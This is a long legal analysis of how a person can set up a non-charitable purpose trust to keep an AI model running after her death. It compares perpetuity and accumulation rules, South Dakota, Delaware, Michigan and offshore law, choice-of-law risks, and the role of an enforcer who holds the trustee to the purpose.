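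According to legalguide.ie's *Purpose Trusts*, Irish public policy still opposes purpose trusts, partly because they tie up property for so long, even though the perpetuities rules no longer apply in Ireland. In Delaware, the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, of Title 25* removed the rule against perpetuities from property held in trust but did not mention purpose trusts. The current version of the section it amended expressly removes the duration rule as well.

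### What must happen and what probably will

Both rules require certainty on the first day, but judges have sometimes been tempted to accept strong probability instead. George Searight, who died in 1948, left his dog Trixie to Florence Hand of Wooster, Ohio. He also left $1,000, from which his executor was to pay her 75 cents a day for the dog's keep. If Trixie died before the money ran out, the rest was to go to whichever of five named people were then alive. The state tax department argued that the arrangement broke the rule against perpetuities.

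In *Searight's Estate* (1950), an Ohio appeal court upheld a gift of $1,000, to be spent at 75 cents a day, because the money would run out well within the time limit. The court calculated that it would last about three years and eight months, and less than five years even if it earned six per cent interest.

Simmons considers this neat but wrong, because the money had to be certain to run out in time and six per cent was only an assumption. The payments came to about 27 per cent of the fund each year, so a fund that earned 28 per cent would never have run out. The court couldn't rely on Trixie's death either, because only human lives count as lives in being and the law doesn't assume that a dog will die within 21 years. Simmons remarks that under the traditional rule even a trust for a mayfly would fail. In the 1894 English case *Re Wood*, it made no difference that the trust would almost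 certainly have ended within four years.

Simmons's criticism is stronger against the length of Trixie's trust than against the gift of what remained. Each of the five people had to be alive at Trixie's death to share, so each share would vest during that person's lifetime or not at all, which satisfies Gray's rule. But the trust could in theory have lasted more than 21 years after all five had died, which violates the duration rule. Repealing only the rule against perpetuities would not have fixed the duration problem.

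The same test is harder for a server fund to meet. Suppose Ben has $100,000 to run the Model, and the machines, electricity and labour cost $2,000 a month. Without any investment return, the money lasts fifty months. A judge who followed *Searight's Estate* would uphold the trust, since fifty months is far less than 21 years. A judge who applied the strict rule would ask whether the fund could last longer than 21 years, and it easily could. If running costs fell to $300 a month within the first year, an investment return of five per cent would cover them indefinitely. Ben could reasonably hope for a steep fall in the price of computing, whereas no dog could live forever.

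Setting the trust to last "for as long as the Model can still run" doesn't solve this. That period has no certain end, because files can last indefinitely if people keep copying them, and a model, like Trixie, is not a life in being.

Lawyers usually deal with the problem through a savings clause, which ensures that the trust ends within the permitted period. Anna's clause could end the trust 21 years after the death of the last of her relatives who were alive when she died. George Bernard Shaw's will used a larger group, the living descendants of King George V, and allowed twenty years after the last of their deaths. A larger group with more babies in it will probably last longer. Simmons estimates that a trust with such a clause would likely last around ninety years, which may be long enough for the care of a dog but not for a trust meant to be permanent.

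Some states have softened the test. Under the "wait-and-see" approach, a court looks at what has happened instead of everything that might have. Searight's gift would satisfy this test. A perpetual trust would gain some time, but it would eventually reach the end of the period.

### Saving the income

A trust that has to replace its machines every few years needs to save some of its income, and Anna may also want to build up the endowment before she lets Ben run the Model. The rule against accumulations limits how long a trust may save its income.

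The rule comes from the will of Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797. He left more than £600,000 in trust and ordered the trustees to save the income until all his sons, and all his grandchildren then living, had died. One estimate put the eventual total at £140 million. The House of Lords upheld the will in 1805 because the saving would not outlast the perpetuities period. Parliament imposed a stricter limit on later settlors, which remained in English law until 2009. Thellusson's own trust lasted less than 59 years and left only a modest sum after the trustees' mistakes and the costs of litigation.

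More than a dozen American states once copied the English legislation, and most have since dropped it. But Simmons warns that some states still limit how long trusts can save income to the perpetuities period, and that some courts apply this limit as common law even without a statute. Sitkoff (2004), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, pointed out that repealing the rule against perpetuities could make this neglected rule important again, because perpetual trusts are more likely than others to save income.

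Simmons sees another danger for purpose trusts. An ordinary trust avoids accumulating income by distributing it to beneficiaries. If Ben pays for electricity, he arguably hasn't distributed anything to anyone, so an opponent might say that all the trust's income is accumulated. This argument seems strained, since money paid to the power company is no longer building up in the trust. Income that Ben saves is more vulnerable to the challenge.

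A Pennsylvania case suggests how a court might react to a very long savings plan. Frank James died in 1960 and left the residue of his estate in trust for the Masonic Homes at Elizabethtown. Every twenty years, the trustee was to pay out half of the income received since the last payment and add the other half to the fund. After 220 years the share paid out would rise to three quarters, and after 400 years the homes would receive everything. The executor expected about $52,500 to go into the trust, which at three per cent compound interest would grow to about $14.4 million by March 2360. According to the dissenting opinion in the lower court, the total at six per cent would be more than $19 billion.

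A Pennsylvania statute exempted charitable trusts from its limits on accumulation, and half of the lower court's judges had applied it literally. In *James Estate*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the legislature could only have meant to exempt reasonable accumulations (Roberts, 1964). James's will gave no reason for a delay of four centuries, during which present needs would go unmet. The court contrasted James's will with Benjamin Franklin's, under which a fund grew over 200 years but made loans to young craftsmen throughout. It struck down the savings plan and ordered the trustee to pay the income to the homes as it came in. A lower court later relied on *James Estate* to invalidate directions to save income for between 500 and 1,000 years, in a case that reached the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1979).

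The law favours charitable trusts like these, so Anna could hardly expect better treatment in a state that still has the rule. She might also lose more, because a purpose trust has nobody to receive the income, as the homes could when the court struck down James's plan. If Ben can't usefully spend the income on the Model, a judge might give it to Anna's heirs. Anna would be wise to copy Franklin and have the Model in use while the fund grows. She should also say what the savings are for, such as replacing the machines every six years, and stop them once they reach the amount needed.

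### Twenty-one years, a thousand years or no limit

American states differ on how long a purpose trust may last. The Uniform Trust Code limits enforcement of a general non-charitable purpose trust to 21 years. Michigan did not adopt that section of the Code but has a similar limit. Greenleaf Trust's *What's the Purpose of a Revival Trust?* (2018) quotes the Michigan provision, which lets the trustee perform such a trust "for 21 years, but no longer", even if the trust's terms contemplate a longer duration.

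This is better for the settlor than the common law, under which a trust with no certain end is void from the start. Under Michigan's statute, Ben could run the Model for 21 years before having to give up the money. Missouri's wording, as reported in Trusts and Powers' *Honorary Trusts* (2013), limits enforcement of the trust but not its performance. A trustee there might therefore argue that he could continue voluntarily after the deadline, but whoever was due to receive the remaining money would surely object.

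Greenleaf, a Michigan trust company, suggests getting around the limit by also giving some living people modest rights, such as the use of the trust's property or payments towards their health insurance. This hybrid purpose trust might qualify for the longer period allowed for family trusts. The plan would be risky in California, whose Probate Code applies the 21-year limit "whether or not there is a beneficiary who can seek enforcement or termination".

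Other states have replaced the old perpetuities period with a long fixed one, which is 365 years in Nevada, 500 in Arizona and 1,000 in Wyoming. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Nonvested property interest; general power of appointment; validity; exception* (2026), for example, extends Gray's rule by saving an interest that "either vests or terminates within five hundred years". That doesn't necessarily let a trust with no beneficiary last for 500 years, so a settlor like Anna would have to check separately that the state's purpose-trust law allows it.

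South Dakota Codified Laws' *Trusts for specific charitable or noncharitable purposes selected by trustee* (2006) allowed a trustee to carry out a non-charitable purpose "for twenty-one years but no longer". The legislature amended the section in 2008 and 2011, and by 2014 it had replaced the limit with a provision that neither the common-law rule against perpetuities nor the duration rule was in force in the state. After a further amendment in 2018, the present section, as the South Dakota Legislature publishes it, removes the common-law rule against perpetuities, "any rule restricting the accumulation of income" and "any common law rule limiting the duration of noncharitable purpose trusts". This wording is clear, but the section went from the 21-year limit to this clause in only twelve years, and a future legislature could change it again.

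Delaware's property code has nearly the same effect. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* protects interests in trust property from both the common-law rule against perpetuities and the duration rule. It also validates any direction to save income. The weights, the money, the computers and any shares that Ben holds can therefore stay in the trust without a time limit.

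Delaware treats land differently. A parcel may stay in a trust for 110 years from the day it enters the trust or the day the trust becomes irrevocable, whichever is later. The trustee must then distribute it as though the trust had ended. If the deed doesn't cover this, the land goes to the people receiving the trust's income. A purpose trust has no such people, so the land goes to whoever would inherit from the settlor if she had died at that moment. If Anna's trust bought a data centre in 2040, her distant heirs could own it in 2150, even if the Model's machines were still inside.

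The same section does not count a share in a company as land, even if the company owns only land. Anna can therefore avoid the limit by having a limited liability company buy the data centre and putting her interest in the company into the trust. If the company later ceases to exist and the land passes to the trust, the trustee may transfer the land to a new company. Ben and his successors would have to maintain the company's registration for centuries, but this is little work compared with running the data centre.

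### The argument from state constitutions

A state's constitution may forbid perpetual trusts that its legislature has allowed. *State Constitution Perpetuities Provisions* (Raatz, 2017) lists nine states whose constitutions prohibit perpetuities: Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. South Dakota and Delaware are not among them.

Sitkoff and Horowitz (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, argue that five of these states have passed perpetual-trust statutes that their constitutions do not permit. The framers wanted to prevent entails, which kept land in a family for generations by leaving no one free to dispose of it. On this argument, a perpetual family trust is effectively an entail because it does much the same with wealth. Sitkoff and Horowitz conclude that courts in the nine states may not recognise perpetual trusts, including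 those made under another state's law, which could matter to a settlor who lives in one of the nine.

Raatz replies that when the early constitutions were written, "perpetuity" meant property that nobody had the power to sell, and that the concern with remote vesting came later. A trustee can normally sell one investment and buy another, so the property stays on the market. Gray himself dismissed several of these constitutional clauses as "simply pieces of declamation", at least where remote vesting was concerned. Raatz compares his opponents to people who would stretch a ban on texting with a hand-operated device while driving to cover a device that works by thought. Banning both might be sensible, but he thinks the legislature should make that decision.

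The few decisions so far mostly favour Raatz. In 2010 the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld that state's repeal of the rule, holding that the constitution forbade only unreasonable restraints on selling property. An Arizona trial court had reached a similar result in 2009. In 2015 the Nevada Supreme Court followed its legislature's policy on perpetuities in a dispute between mining companies over a commercial agreement. A trade article announced the decision as *Nevada Supreme Court Approves 365-Year Dynasty Trusts*, which overstates it, because the case did not involve a family trust.

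In 2018 the Arizona Attorney General advised that both the 500-year period and the state's provision for perpetual trusts were probably unconstitutional. Arizona's constitution forbids any law "permitting any perpetuity or entailment", which the Attorney General considered a stricter ban than North Carolina's. The Attorney General also rejected the argument based on the trustee's power of sale, because the family's interests in the proceeds could keep vesting for ever. But an attorney general's opinion doesn't repeal a statute, and the 500-year period was still in the Arizona code in 2026.

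Neither side was writing about software, and neither argument fits a purpose trust exactly. Anna's trust doesn't pass wealth down a family, so the comparison with an entail is weaker. But Raatz's defence of family trusts depends partly on each generation having the power to give the property away outright. He accepts that if nobody has such a power and the property never fully vests, a court that applied the ban to interests in trusts could reasonably find a forbidden perpetuity. In a trust for the Model alone, nobody has that power unless Anna gives it to someone. In any of the nine states, she should let the trustee sell the assets and give a living person the power to end the trust. Even then, a settlor who can choose another state has little reason to take the risk.

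### One trust under four laws

Suppose Anna, now much richer, signs a deed on January 1, 2027. She gives Ben $3 million, the Model's files and a small data centre, and requires him and his successors to keep the Model running for ever. Ben must save half the income for the first fifty years. If the trust ends, everything left goes to David, or to his estate if he has died.

In a state that still applies the common-law rules, David's interest is valid because it vests at once, but the trust for the Model is void from the start because it has no certain end. The savings plan, which runs for a fixed fifty years, could also fail. Everyone alive in 2027 could in theory die within the first 28 years, and the saving would then continue for more than 21 years after the last death. The property probably goes straight to David because he is the only person with a valid gift.

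Under Michigan's statute, Ben can run the Model until the start of 2048. He must then hand over the money, the data centre and the files to David, who may keep the Model running or switch it off.

Under Delaware law, the trust for the Model has no time limit and the savings plan is valid. The data centre, however, goes to David's estate at the start of 2137, and the trustee will then have to rent it back or move the machines. If Anna had put the building into a company first, it could have stayed in the trust.

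South Dakota's clause removes all three common-law obstacles and sets no separate term for land. It does not mention the rule against unreasonable restraints on selling property, so the deed should still leave Ben and his successors free to sell the data centre. If Anna lives in Michigan, she must also consider whether a court there would apply South Dakota's law to her trust.

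## Choosing the governing law: South Dakota, Delaware and offshore

Anna can choose the law that governs her trust by naming it in the deed. South Dakota and Delaware are the obvious American choices because both have removed the time limits on purpose trusts, and several offshore islands are also possible. Her choice affects which purposes are valid, who can be trustee and how much the trustee can decide alone. But a court elsewhere may refuse to apply the law she names, and Anna lives in Michigan, whose law would stop Ben after 21 years.

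### South Dakota and Delaware compared

South Dakota's rules on purpose trusts are in the South Dakota Legislature's *Fiduciaries and Trusts*. Delaware's are mainly in section 3556 of the Delaware Code's *Decedents’ Estates and Fiduciary Relations*.

| | South Dakota | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Valid purposes | Care, maintenance or preservation of "any other property", and any other lawful non-charitable purpose | Any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment" |
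| Owning the thing maintained | Expressly allowed | No express rule, but nothing in section 3556 prevents it |
| Doubtful wording | Courts must favour validity | No equivalent in section 3556 |
| Trustee's discretion | Full discretion over the meaning of the purpose and over spending, unless the deed limits it | General trustee powers, unless the deed limits them |
| No trustee in office | A court names one | Whoever the deed empowers, then in some cases the beneficiaries, then the Court of Chancery |
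| Routine filings | None, unless the enforcer, a court or the deed requires them | None for most modern trusts, unless the deed or a court requires them |
| Payments to suppliers | No special rule | Payment alone does not make the recipient a beneficiary |
| Beneficiaries alongside the purpose | Valid, but usually with separate shares | No special rule |

South Dakota's list of valid purposes nearly describes Anna's plan. "Maintenance" and "preservation" fit a stored model, and "continuation" arguably fits a model that Ben has to run. The disks that hold the files are certainly property, though an heir might object that the weights aren't, since it is unsettled whether anyone can own the copyright in them. Even if a court regarded the weights as mere information, the list's last category would cover the trust, because it requires only a lawful purpose. Anna can cite both that category and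 the property category in the deed.

Unclear wording is also less risky in South Dakota. A court there must read the deed in favour of its validity, and must presume that the settlor meant to impose a duty and not just express a wish. The words that left B free to refuse to care for Fido in the Restatement's example would probably bind him there. But the presumption doesn't supply missing content, so a judge would still struggle with an instruction to keep a companion "as she was".

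Unless the deed provides otherwise, a South Dakota trustee has "full discretion" to interpret the purpose consistently with the deed and to spend income and principal on it. This would help Ben's successor in 2150 decide what "three copies" means when nobody uses disks any more, but it would also help a lazy trustee justify starting the Model once a year and calling it "available". Anna can address this by giving the trustee discretion over methods, such as the choice of chips and hosting company, while fixing the level of service herself.

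South Dakota also excuses the trustee from routine reports, accounts and registration, which saves money and keeps the trust private. It even excuses "separate maintenance of funds", although keeping trust money apart from other money is normally a basic duty of trustees. The trustee still may not use the money for himself, but after a century without reports or separate accounts, it could be hard to work out which money belonged to the trust. The deed should therefore require separate accounts and a yearly report that includes the results of the hash checks. The trustee may also register the trust with a local court, under the South Dakota Legislature's *Registration of trust in court at principal place of administration*, to create a record outside his own office.

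### Adding beneficiaries

Suppose Anna wants her $3 million to pay for Clara's education as well as the Model. This would be a hybrid purpose trust, which South Dakota expressly allows. Because Clara and the Model would both need money at the same time, the trustee would have to keep at least two shares, one for her and one for the purpose. If he didn't and Clara lost money as a result, she could claim damages from him.

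Separate shares prevent the trustee from spending Clara's tuition on new chips and protect the Model's share from claims made on Clara's behalf. But Anna has to decide on the division in advance or give someone the power to change it. If she puts $1 million in Clara's share and the price of computing then doubles, the trustee cannot simply borrow from that share. The rule does not apply if the interests come one after the other, so Anna could instead have the trust support Clara until she turns 25 and then use everything for the Model.

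Anna's specimen clause mentions descendants, which could accidentally make her trust a hybrid. South Dakota defines a beneficiary as someone with a present or future beneficial interest in the trust, so a descendant might claim such an interest and a separate share. Anna can avoid the argument by stating that descendants may use the Model but have no right to the trust's money. David, who receives whatever is left if the trust ends, probably does have a future interest, but it begins only when the purpose ends, so the trustee doesn't need to set aside a share for him before then.

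Delaware's section has no comparable rules. It seems to allow hybrids, since some of its paragraphs apply only to purpose trusts without an identifiable beneficiary, which implies that some purpose trusts may have one. The deed would have to specify how the trustee should divide the money.

### What Delaware's 2025 amendment changed

Delaware's test is broader than South Dakota's list but less specific about individual purposes. Anna only has to declare her purpose and show that it is not impossible. She doesn't have to prove that the weights are property. Her ranked purposes would still be useful in Delaware if the fund proved too small.

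In 2025 Delaware's legislature revised the section to bring it into line with newer statutes elsewhere, according to the official summary in Plural Policy's *HB 103* (2025). No member of either house voted against the bill. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* took effect on August 21, 2025, and applies to trusts regardless of when they were created. One change provides that a person does not become a beneficiary "solely because" the trust pays that person in carrying out its purpose, unless the deed says otherwise.

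This matters because a trust for a model spends nearly all its money on people and companies. Suppose Ben pays a hosting company $2,000 a month and an engineer $30,000 to port the Model to new chips. An opponent could argue that the trust exists for the benefit of the people it pays. If a court agreed, the hosting company might claim a right to see the accounts, or object when Ben moved the Model to a cheaper competitor. Some changes to the trust might also require the company's consent.

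The argument was always weak for an ordinary supplier. A company that hosts the Model can sue Ben under its contract if he doesn't pay, like any other creditor, without being a beneficiary. The amendment is more useful for people whose position is less clear, such as a retired engineer whom the trust pays every year to keep an old emulator working. But the word "solely" limits it. If the deed gives that engineer $50,000 a year for life whether or not she does any work, she has more than a payment in furtherance of the purpose, and a court could well treat her as a beneficiary.

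South Dakota law has no equivalent provision, but its definition of a beneficiary probably leads to the same result, since a company that sells computing to a trust has no beneficial interest in the trust.

Citations to the Delaware rule should use the current code's numbering. The 2025 Act labelled the parts of section 3556 (a) to (h), but the code now labels them (1) to (8), so the rule about payments is subsection (b) in the Act and paragraph (2) in the code.

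### Risks in Delaware's general rules for trustees

Some of the more important Delaware rules for Anna are in the Delaware Code's general provisions on trustees, which apply unless the deed limits them. A Delaware trustee may "abandon or decline to administer" property that has no value or too little to justify administering it. This power makes sense for a worthless share certificate, but it could also cover a copy of an open-weight model, which has no market price because anyone can download another for free. The trustee would still have to respect the declared purpose, so abandoning the Model would probably be a breach of trust. Anna would be safer excluding the power for everything listed in Schedule A.

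Delaware also limits the trustee's personal liability. A trustee who signs a hosting contract and discloses that he is acting as trustee isn't personally liable on it, unless the contract says he is. If the Model injures someone, the trustee is personally liable only for his own wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A court in the state where the injury happened might apply a different rule, but this protection should make it easier to find a company willing to run the Model rather than just store it. Under Delaware law, Anna's heirs would also have at most two years from her death to challenge whether the trust was validly created, and the trustee can shorten this to 120 days by sending them a written notice.

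Trustee vacancies are a greater danger over a long period. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a procedure that Delaware created in July 2026 for filling them. It applies when the deed has no effective way to choose a successor, or when the person with the power to choose one fails to do so within 60 days of hearing about the vacancy. The people who may currently receive money from the trust and those who would receive its property if it ended can then choose a new trustee by unanimous agreement, without going to court.

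Nobody can currently receive money as a beneficiary of Anna's trust, and only David has an interest in the property. Read literally, the new procedure could therefore let David choose the trustee of a trust he would like to see fail. A judge might decide that the legislature was thinking only of family trusts, but Anna shouldn't rely on that. She can name several successor trustees and then an institution that must choose the next one. In South Dakota, a court names the trustee if the deed's arrangements run out, which is slower but doesn't leave the choice to David.

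South Dakota looks slightly better for a trust whose only aim is to maintain a model, because its statute describes that aim almost exactly and requires courts to support it. Delaware's rule about payments and its protection for trustees are useful, but Anna could write most of their substance into a South Dakota deed. She could not use a Delaware deed to require courts to support the trust's aim.

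### The offshore islands

Offshore purpose trusts developed mainly for business. The law firm Appleby, in *Purpose trusts: Bermuda’s answer to modern asset structuring*, describes their main role as an "insulator". In a typical arrangement, a bank and an airline want aircraft to be held by a separate company that neither of them owns, so a trustee holds the company's shares on a purpose trust. Offshore trustees are therefore used to trusts without beneficiaries, but much less used to keeping software or AI models running. Many of these business trusts also end when the loan behind the deal is repaid.

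The Cayman Islands created STAR trusts by legislation in 1997, naming them after the Special Trusts Alternative Regime. Carey Olsen (2021), another offshore law firm, explains that a STAR trust can be for people, purposes or both, as long as the purposes are lawful and not contrary to public policy. The deed must state that the regime applies. According to Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025), the trustee must be, or include, a trust company licensed in Cayman, so Ben could not be the sole trustee.

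Under the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2017 Revision)* (2017), a vague purpose does not automatically make a STAR trust void. The deed can give someone the power to decide what the purpose means, and if it doesn't, the court can try to do so. This may be the regime's most attractive feature for somebody with an unusual purpose, and it would have helped the trustees of the *Observer*. A STAR trust cannot hold land in Cayman directly, but it can own a company that does.

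Bermuda requires a non-charitable purpose to be certain enough for the trustee to carry out, lawful, and not contrary to public policy. This test replaced the stricter one in the 1989 Act in 1998, so the law no longer expressly requires a purpose, such as keeping an old chatbot, to be reasonable. The 1998 reform also dropped a requirement that at least one trustee belong to a list of local professionals, although a company in the business of acting as trustee in Bermuda generally needs a licence.

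The British Virgin Islands kept the older, stricter test. The purpose must be specific, reasonable and possible, and at least one trustee must be a "designated person", a category that includes locally licensed trust companies. A clause listing files and hashes is specific, but the purpose may not count as reasonable, especially if nobody uses the model.

Jersey's 1984 trusts law, as amended, allows non-charitable purpose trusts if the deed provides for an enforcer. A Jersey trust fails if its terms are too uncertain to perform, and it can't apply directly to land in Jersey. Guernsey's 2007 law also allows non-charitable purpose trusts if there is an enforcer.

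Guernsey provides the closest precedent in software. dYdX is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on a decentralised protocol, which no single company controls. Its token-holders vote on how to spend a common fund. In 2022 they approved a Guernsey purpose trust to run a grants programme, and later another to handle operations. The trustees can sign leases and open bank accounts on behalf of the token-holders, who can't easily do so as a group.

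This shows that professional advisers will use a purpose trust to support software, but it is weak evidence for Anna's plan. The token-holders are alive, they care about the money, and they can vote on whether to provide more. Nobody has had to keep those trusts going after the people who wanted them died.

For an American settlor, an offshore trust adds a licensed foreign trustee and a second legal system but offers little advantage over a South Dakota trust. Offshore trusts make more sense for someone who already keeps money in the jurisdiction. They also appeal to settlors from countries with forced heirship, where the law reserves part of an estate for the deceased's children. Cayman law, for example, protects Cayman trusts from such claims. A Cayman trustee might have trouble getting the Model if it isn't openly available, because the United States restricts some technology exports and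 could treat sending the weights abroad as one.

### Scotland

Scotland, an onshore jurisdiction, recognises private purpose trusts under the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024, a general reform of its domestic trust law. The Act also removes old restrictions on saving income, and Scots law never had the English rule against perpetuities. A settlor in Edinburgh could therefore create a long-lasting trust for a model under her own country's law, without having to persuade a Scottish judge to apply South Dakota law.

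Ministers bring most of the Act's trust provisions into force by regulations, so a settlor has to check that the relevant ones apply when she signs. A general power to create purpose trusts also probably doesn't prevent a court from objecting to a machine that nobody uses, as the Scottish judges in Miss M'Caig's case objected to her statues.

### Tying the trust to the chosen place

Lawyers distinguish a trust's governing law from its situs, the place where the trustee administers it. The governing law decides whether the trust is valid and how long it can last. The situs affects daily matters, such as what powers the trustee has and which court supervises the trustee. Greenleaf Trust's *Trust Situs is Not Trust Governing Law* explains that a perpetuities limit concerns validity, so moving a Michigan trust's situs to Delaware does not remove it. The Delaware Code also provides that a trust's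 duration does not change merely because its administration moves to the state. If Anna creates a Michigan trust that lasts 21 years, she can't make it perpetual just by hiring a Delaware trustee in the twentieth year.

Changing the governing law itself can have more effect. Conyers (2018), a law firm with offices in several offshore centres, reported a case about three Cayman STAR trusts that had changed their governing law to Bermuda's. In August 2009, Bermuda abolished its rule against perpetuities for most new trusts. The three trusts had been created before then, to preserve family wealth for more than 100 years, and moved to Bermuda law afterwards, so the trustees needed to know whether the old rule applied to the trusts. The judge held that it did not, and that he could have lifted it if it had. The question arose only because the trusts had beneficiaries. It would not have arisen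 for Anna's trust, because Conyers noted that the rule already did not apply to pure purpose trusts.

The South Dakota Legislature's *When state law or jurisdiction provision valid, effective, and conclusive* makes a governing-law clause "conclusive" if the trust has three connections to the state. Some of the trust's assets, or physical evidence of them, must be in South Dakota. A bank or brokerage account in Sioux Falls is enough, so the Model can run somewhere else. At least one trustee must be a "qualified person", which in practice usually means a South Dakota trust company. Some of the administration must also take place in the state, such as keeping the records and preparing the tax return. If the trust has all three connections, South Dakota law decides its validity, its meaning and the trustee's powers, as Counsel Stack's *S.D. Codified Laws § 55-3-40* sets out. The list isn't exclusive,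 so a trust that lacks one of them might still come under South Dakota law, but the trustee would have to argue for it.

Whether a trust counts as administered in Delaware depends mainly on its trustees. A trust with one trustee qualifies if that trustee lives in the state or is a company with a trust office there. A trust with several trustees qualifies if its only corporate trustee has such an office or, when all the trustees are individuals, if at least half of them live in Delaware. Delaware law then governs the trust's administration, even if the deed contains a general clause choosing another state's law.

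Anna can prevent such a change by stating that her chosen law will always govern administration, wherever the trustee is. Without that statement, a court may let the law follow the trustee. The Peierls family, for example, wanted to replace Bank of America with Northern Trust and move several old trusts to Delaware, according to the Delaware Courts. Greenleaf Trust quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's view that a settlor's first choice of administrative law does not bind for ever unless evidence shows she meant it "always" to govern.

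However, some flexibility is useful in a trust meant to last centuries. Anna should permanently specify which law governs the trust's validity but let someone move its administration elsewhere, in case South Dakota's trust companies become expensive or its legislature changes its trust law.

### When another court may refuse

South Dakota's legislature can make a choice-of-law clause conclusive in its own state's courts, but not in Michigan's. Under the Uniform Trust Code's general rule, a court applies the law named in the trust deed unless doing so would violate a strong public policy of the place with the closest connection to the issue.

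In 2013, a bankruptcy court in Washington State refused to apply the Alaska law chosen in a trust's terms. Donald Huber, a Washington property developer, had put most of his assets into the trust but could still benefit from it, and Alaska law protected it from his creditors. One trustee was an Alaskan company, but the trust's only asset in Alaska was a $10,000 certificate of deposit. The court applied Washington law, which did not allow people to shelter their own money this way.

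*Huber* suggests that a small bank account and a local trustee may not be enough, even though they largely satisfy South Dakota's statute. But Huber's trust would have hurt his creditors. A court would probably object less to Anna's trust if she can pay her debts and keeps no benefit for herself, because the trust would then disappoint only her heirs, who had no right to the money while she was alive. The risk is higher in the nine states whose constitutions prohibit perpetuities, because an heir there can rely on the constitution and not just an ordinary statute.

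Between countries, the Hague Trusts Convention generally upholds the settlor's choice of law in places that have adopted it. It covers trusts for "a specified purpose" as well as those for beneficiaries. The United Kingdom is a member, so an English judge might recognise Anna's South Dakota trust even though she couldn't create it under English law. The judge could still refuse on grounds of public policy. The United States has not ratified the Convention, and Phillips Nizer's *The Hague Convention on Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code* points out that ratification would not oblige American states to apply it among themselves.

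Land is different. Courts normally apply the law of the place where it lies, whatever the deed provides.

### A Michigan settlor, a South Dakota trustee and servers in Ohio

Suppose Anna signs her deed in Michigan on January 1, 2027, and chooses South Dakota law. A South Dakota trust company becomes the trustee, holds the $3 million in an account in Sioux Falls, and keeps the records there. It rents servers in Ohio from a hosting company based in California. Anna dies in 2040. In January 2048, David asks a Michigan court to rule that the trust has reached Michigan's 21-year limit and that the money is his.

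The trust company will first argue that the Michigan court has no power over it. It can rely on *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958), in which a woman set up a trust with a Delaware trust company and later moved to Florida, where she died. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Florida's courts had no jurisdiction over the trustee, which did no business in the state. Delaware's courts could therefore ignore the Florida judgment. The argument fails if Anna's trust company has an office in Michigan, and it is much weaker if Ben, who lives in Michigan, is still a co-trustee, because the court can give him orders. Anna would do better to make the South Dakota company the sole trustee and have Ben advise it on technical matters.

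If the Michigan court does have jurisdiction, it must decide which law applies. David will argue that the words "but no longer" in Michigan's statute express a strong policy. The trustee will answer that Michigan now lets many family trusts last far longer, so its policy against long trusts can't be very strong. The trustee will add that the trustee, the money and the records have been in South Dakota for 21 years. The trustee has the better argument, but the outcome isn't certain. If David won, South Dakota's courts would generally have to respect the judgment, because the US Constitution requires states to honour each other's final judgments.

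Anna's position would be weaker if she had created the trust in her will, because a Michigan probate court would control her property before any of it reached South Dakota, and David could object in that court. Funding the trust during her lifetime avoids this.

The Ohio servers have little effect on the trust's validity, since the trust only rents them and the Model is just a set of files stored on them. But an Ohio court can order a local data centre to switch a machine off, and Ohio's rules on electricity and computing apply to the data centre. If the trust bought the servers, a creditor with a judgment against it could have them seized in Ohio. Keeping a copy of the files in another state, as Anna's specimen clause in effect already requires, limits the damage.

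The hosting company's location matters mainly because its contract will probably specify California law and require disputes to go to a court or arbitrator there. The contract also sets how much notice the company must give before it deletes the files, although South Dakota law determines whether the trustee had the power to sign it. If the company goes bankrupt, the trustee may have to recover the files through a court in a third state.

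Finally, if the trustee buys the building in Ohio, the South Dakota Legislature's *Title 55 governs actions of trustee as party to transaction* treats South Dakota as the place of the transaction and applies South Dakota law to the trustee's actions. An Ohio judge would still apply Ohio law to the ownership of the building, and might not let a trust without beneficiaries hold it forever. Owning the building through a company, as under Delaware's limit on land, would reduce this risk.

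## Appointing an enforcer who can hold the trustee to the purpose

David and the trust company can look after their own interests, but the Model can't object if somebody switches it off. Purpose-trust statutes therefore provide for an enforcer, who has a beneficiary's right to ask for accounts and to sue but lacks a beneficiary's motive to do so. Clara would sue Ben to recover her own school fees, whereas an enforcer who wins a case about a chatbot receives only her fee.

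### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose Anna appoints Ellen, a software engineer she once worked with, as enforcer, and dies in 2040. The deed specifies South Dakota law and requires the trust company in Sioux Falls to keep the Model running on rented servers in Ohio.

In March 2045, Ellen asks for the past year's accounts and the results of the last hash check. South Dakota excuses trustees from routine reports, but the trust company has to answer a reasonable demand from her. The statute sets no deadline, so Anna's deed gives the company thirty days.

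The accounts show that payments to the hosting company stopped the previous June, but the trust company kept taking its own fee. Ellen tries to use the Model and finds the servers are off. The trust company explains that nobody had used the Model for five months, that the hosting company had raised its price, and that a South Dakota trustee has full discretion over spending. The last point fails because Anna's deed fixes the level of service.

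Ellen demands in writing that the company restart the Model. When it doesn't, she petitions a South Dakota court. She doesn't have to show that the breach harmed her, because the statute lets an enforcer petition about any matter concerning the purpose or the trust's administration. Her evidence is the deed, the accounts and a record of the day she found the servers off.

The judge can order the trust company to restart the Model by a certain date and to repay into the trust fund any fees it took for work it didn't do. If the company still does nothing, the judge can transfer the trust property to another trustee, which the statute expressly allows when the purpose requires it. The new trustee will need the files, the encryption keys and the hosting contract, so the deed should require the old one to hand them over.

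If the trust company has deleted every copy of the Model, any money Ellen wins in court won't bring it back. So she should keep her own copy if the licence allows it, and check often enough to find problems while a court can still fix them.

### South Dakota's rules

The South Dakota Legislature's *Enforcement of purpose of trust by enforcer* requires a purpose trust to have an enforcer. If nobody is acting under the deed, the court must appoint someone, and the trust can't fail for lack of an enforcer. The enforcer is a fiduciary, so she must put the trust's purpose ahead of her own interests. Unless the deed provides otherwise, she can charge a reasonable fee, and a majority can act when there are several enforcers.

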